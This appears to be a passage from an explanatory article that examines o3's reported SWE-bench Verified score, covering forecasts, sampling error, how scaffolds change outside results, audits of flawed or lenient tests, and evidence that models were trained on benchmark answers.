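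The 71.7% baseline was also higher than the score of any model the public could use. The released o3 scored slightly lower, and the top score accepted on the leaderboard did not pass 71.7% until late May. There was therefore almost no progress on the December figure for five months. Scores rose by 18.7 points during 2025 if measured from the leaderboard's 62.2%.

Epoch AI found signs of a similar overreaction on FrontierMath, where o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above it.

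But the baseline cannot be the whole explanation. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, submitted predictions on 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement, so they could not have been an overreaction to o3. Cotra still reported in Planned Obsolescence having overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Respondents who expected companies to optimize for SWE-bench also had a reason to forecast high scores regardless of the starting score.

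The many high forecasts are also weaker evidence of a general pattern than they seem. Members of the AI Futures Project helped run the survey and wrote *AI 2027*, and one of the Manifold markets copied the survey's question. Many of the forecasters probably read the same arguments, so their errors were not independent.

In 2026 the error reversed, and forecasts turned out too low. In February, Keenable said the curve was flattening, with Opus 4.6 only half a point above its predecessor. Scores then rose more than 12 points in about two months. Traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave 2026 a 41% chance in December 2025 and an 82% chance by May 2026. About a month after making predictions for 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones on software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

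## Did later testing confirm the score?

There is no record of an outside organization testing the December 2024 version of o3 on SWE-bench Verified, so the 71.7% remains OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI measured a similar score, 69.1%, for the o3 it released in April 2025. Outside testers who ran the released model in coding scaffolds got lower scores, between 46% and 58.4%, probably in large part because their tools and settings suited it less well. Later audits found that the benchmark's tests reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones.

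### The December model

One outside group, the nonprofit ARC Prize, tested o3 before the announcement, but on abstract reasoning puzzles rather than coding. Its puzzle set, ARC-AGI, is easy for people and hard for AI systems. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

Before the April release, OpenAI also gave early checkpoints of o3 to outside assessors, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and government AI institutes in the US and UK. OpenAI's system card describes their work on autonomy, deception, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical risks, but does not mention any of them running SWE-bench.

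OpenAI never released the December model, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. They can't substitute the April model, because OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the other differences. The released o3 could read images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had further training for chat and products. OpenAI had also trained the December model on 75% of the first ARC-AGI dataset, but did not train the released model directly on that dataset.

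The released o3 scored 53% on the ARC-AGI puzzles at its medium reasoning setting, against about 76% for the December model's cheaper run. But training on those puzzles would hardly help a model repair software, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the two versions differed at coding.

### Is 69.1% really lower than 71.7%?

The 69.1% appears in a chart that OpenAI published with a later model, alongside 68.1% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) said in its release announcement that it ran the models at high reasoning effort. It left out 23 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower o3's score to 65.9%. In another OpenAI test, a version of o3 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests scored 71%.

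The 2.6-point drop between December and April is weak evidence that the released model was worse, because sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks it might have contained, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a resolve rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 71.7% on 500 tasks, that is about 2.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 68% to 76%. The released model's score falls inside that range. If the two versions had attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, more than the gap.

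But the two versions attempted largely the same tasks, so a proper test would compare them task by task. On 500 tasks, a 2.6-point gap is 13 tasks. If the December model solved 13 tasks that the released model missed, and the reverse never happened, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the December model alone solved 56 tasks and the released model alone solved 43, the net difference would still be 13, but chance could easily produce it. OpenAI published only overall scores, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

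OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) offers a rough later check on both scores. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. o3 presumably did solve the other 362 of the 500 tasks, or 72.4%, consistently. If "consistently" means nearly always, o3's average in those runs must have been around 70% or higher. OpenAI did not define the word or name the scaffold, and the check still depends on OpenAI's own testing.

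### Outside runs of the released model

Three outside groups have recorded scores for the released o3. The SWE-bench team included o3 in its "bash-only" comparison, which uses the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the team's score for o3, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists the same figure. Vals AI used SWE-agent, an older and more elaborate scaffold, according to its *SWE-bench Benchmark*. A Princeton University project, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or HAL, tested o3 with two scaffolds on a random 50 of the 500 tasks.

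| Tester | Scaffold | Tasks | o3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal tools for editing and debugging | 477 | 69.1% |
| SWE-bench team | mini-SWE-agent, command line only | 500 | 58.4% |
| Vals AI | SWE-agent, at most 150 steps | 500 | 49.8% |
| HAL | SWE-agent | 50 | 46% |
| HAL | HAL Generalist Agent | 50 | 0% |

Gaps of 11 to 19 points on 500 tasks are too large to be sampling error. HAL's results are much less precise because they come from a single run on 50 tasks. The standard error at a score of 46% is about 7 points, so HAL's SWE-agent result is consistent with Vals AI's.

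The 0% is a failure of the model and scaffold together, since the model solved 23 of the same 50 tasks in SWE-agent. Other OpenAI models also did very badly in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. According to HAL's public table, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 44% to 2%, while Claude Opus 4 fell only from 50% to 34%.

In mini-SWE-agent, a plain scaffold, the model writes one shell command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits a patch. In the version that SWE-bench (2025) described when testing GPT-5, the program rejected any reply that did not contain exactly one command. The model had no special tool for searching or editing files, and each task had a limit of 250 steps and $3. The SWE-bench team does not tune the set-up to raise scores. It left GPT-5's reasoning effort at the default, medium, whereas OpenAI had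 tested o3 at high effort.

Developers can test a model with the tools they trained it to use. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), a review for Epoch AI, Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain found that some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly. They report that a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in that scaffold, while its developer had reported 57.6% using Agentless, another scaffold.

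In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits. When it retested key models, they did significantly better. The scaffold is still a simple loop, run on 484 tasks, but it now offers editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats. Because Epoch AI made several changes at once, the scaffold may not account for the whole rise. Epoch AI's written account of the upgrade doesn't include a score for o3.

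These effects probably explain much of o3's lower scores, but the outside runs still cast doubt on how far o3 was ahead of other models. By OpenAI's figures, o3 led GPT-4.1 by 14.5 points. Its lead was only 2.4 points in Vals AI's test and one task in HAL's. o3 may have been unusually sensitive to its scaffold. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored within a point of their SWE-agent results when Vals AI later used mini-SWE-agent, whereas o3's scores in the two scaffolds differ by 8.6 points. However, different teams produced those o3 scores, so other settings may explain some of the difference.

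OpenAI said it achieved its April result without a scaffold customized for the model. But the scaffold was internal, so outsiders could not repeat the run exactly. The 69.1% is best read as o3's performance with tools that suited it, and the 58.4% as its performance with a bare command line.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 kept failing to see whether they were fair. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

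The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining flawed tasks, 5.1% of those audited, had other problems.

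If no system could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. o3's 71.7% would then be much closer to the maximum than it looks.

Epoch AI's estimate of the share of flawed tasks was lower, at 5 to 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries at the time had solved. They checked 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

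OpenAI and Epoch AI disagree mainly over how many difficult tasks are flawed. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were flawed, that would be 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which matches the top of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI's reviewers rejected a much larger share. The two groups looked at different tasks, so the comparison does not show which was right. Neither group checked the tasks that systems usually solve.

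Later scores show that 84% was not a hard limit. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's test, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. It may have guessed what some of the tests required or been trained on the answers, or the auditors may have been too strict.

METR found some evidence that unfair rejections are uncommon. It asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 31 AI-written patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. The sample was small and came from three projects, and a patch can be wrong even when the test it failed was also unfair.

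### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the web framework Django, which the model had evidently learned from Django's release notes.

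OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns to try different prompts, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. Each of the three models gave details of some tasks that it could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

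OpenAI did not run this test on o3, so there is no direct evidence that o3 had memorized answers. But it had probably seen some of the public code. Django alone supplies nearly half the tasks, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that all current models had trained on the code, and probably on the issues too.

o3's failures suggest that its memory of the fixes was limited, at least for the 82 flawed tasks. Memorizing the original fixes would have helped it pass those tests repeatedly, and it did not. But OpenAI chose the audited tasks because o3 struggled with them. They show nothing about whether memory helped with the 362 others, which account for most of its score.

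OpenAI concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, instead. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and none of the models could reproduce a complete fix.

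### Patches that pass but should not

The tests can also be too lenient, which would make o3's score too high. Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first used a language model to write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then generated fixes that looked plausible but were wrong, and added tests to catch any that still passed. In a Django task about database passwords, the original test used only text passwords, so it passed 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

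The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had counted as correct for the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. In the bash-only comparison, o3's score fell from 58.4% to 43.8%. The same proportional drop would lower its December score of 71.7% to about 54%. Language models wrote the new tests and helped judge which patches were wrong, so some of the rejections may be mistakes. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that depended too closely on the original fix.

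In a study published in March 2026, METR instead had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between 2024 and 2025. The study did not include o3, which was also released in that period.

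Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

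Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they would normally use. METR did not interpret the rejections as a limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after getting comments, and METR thought better prompting could resolve many of the problems.
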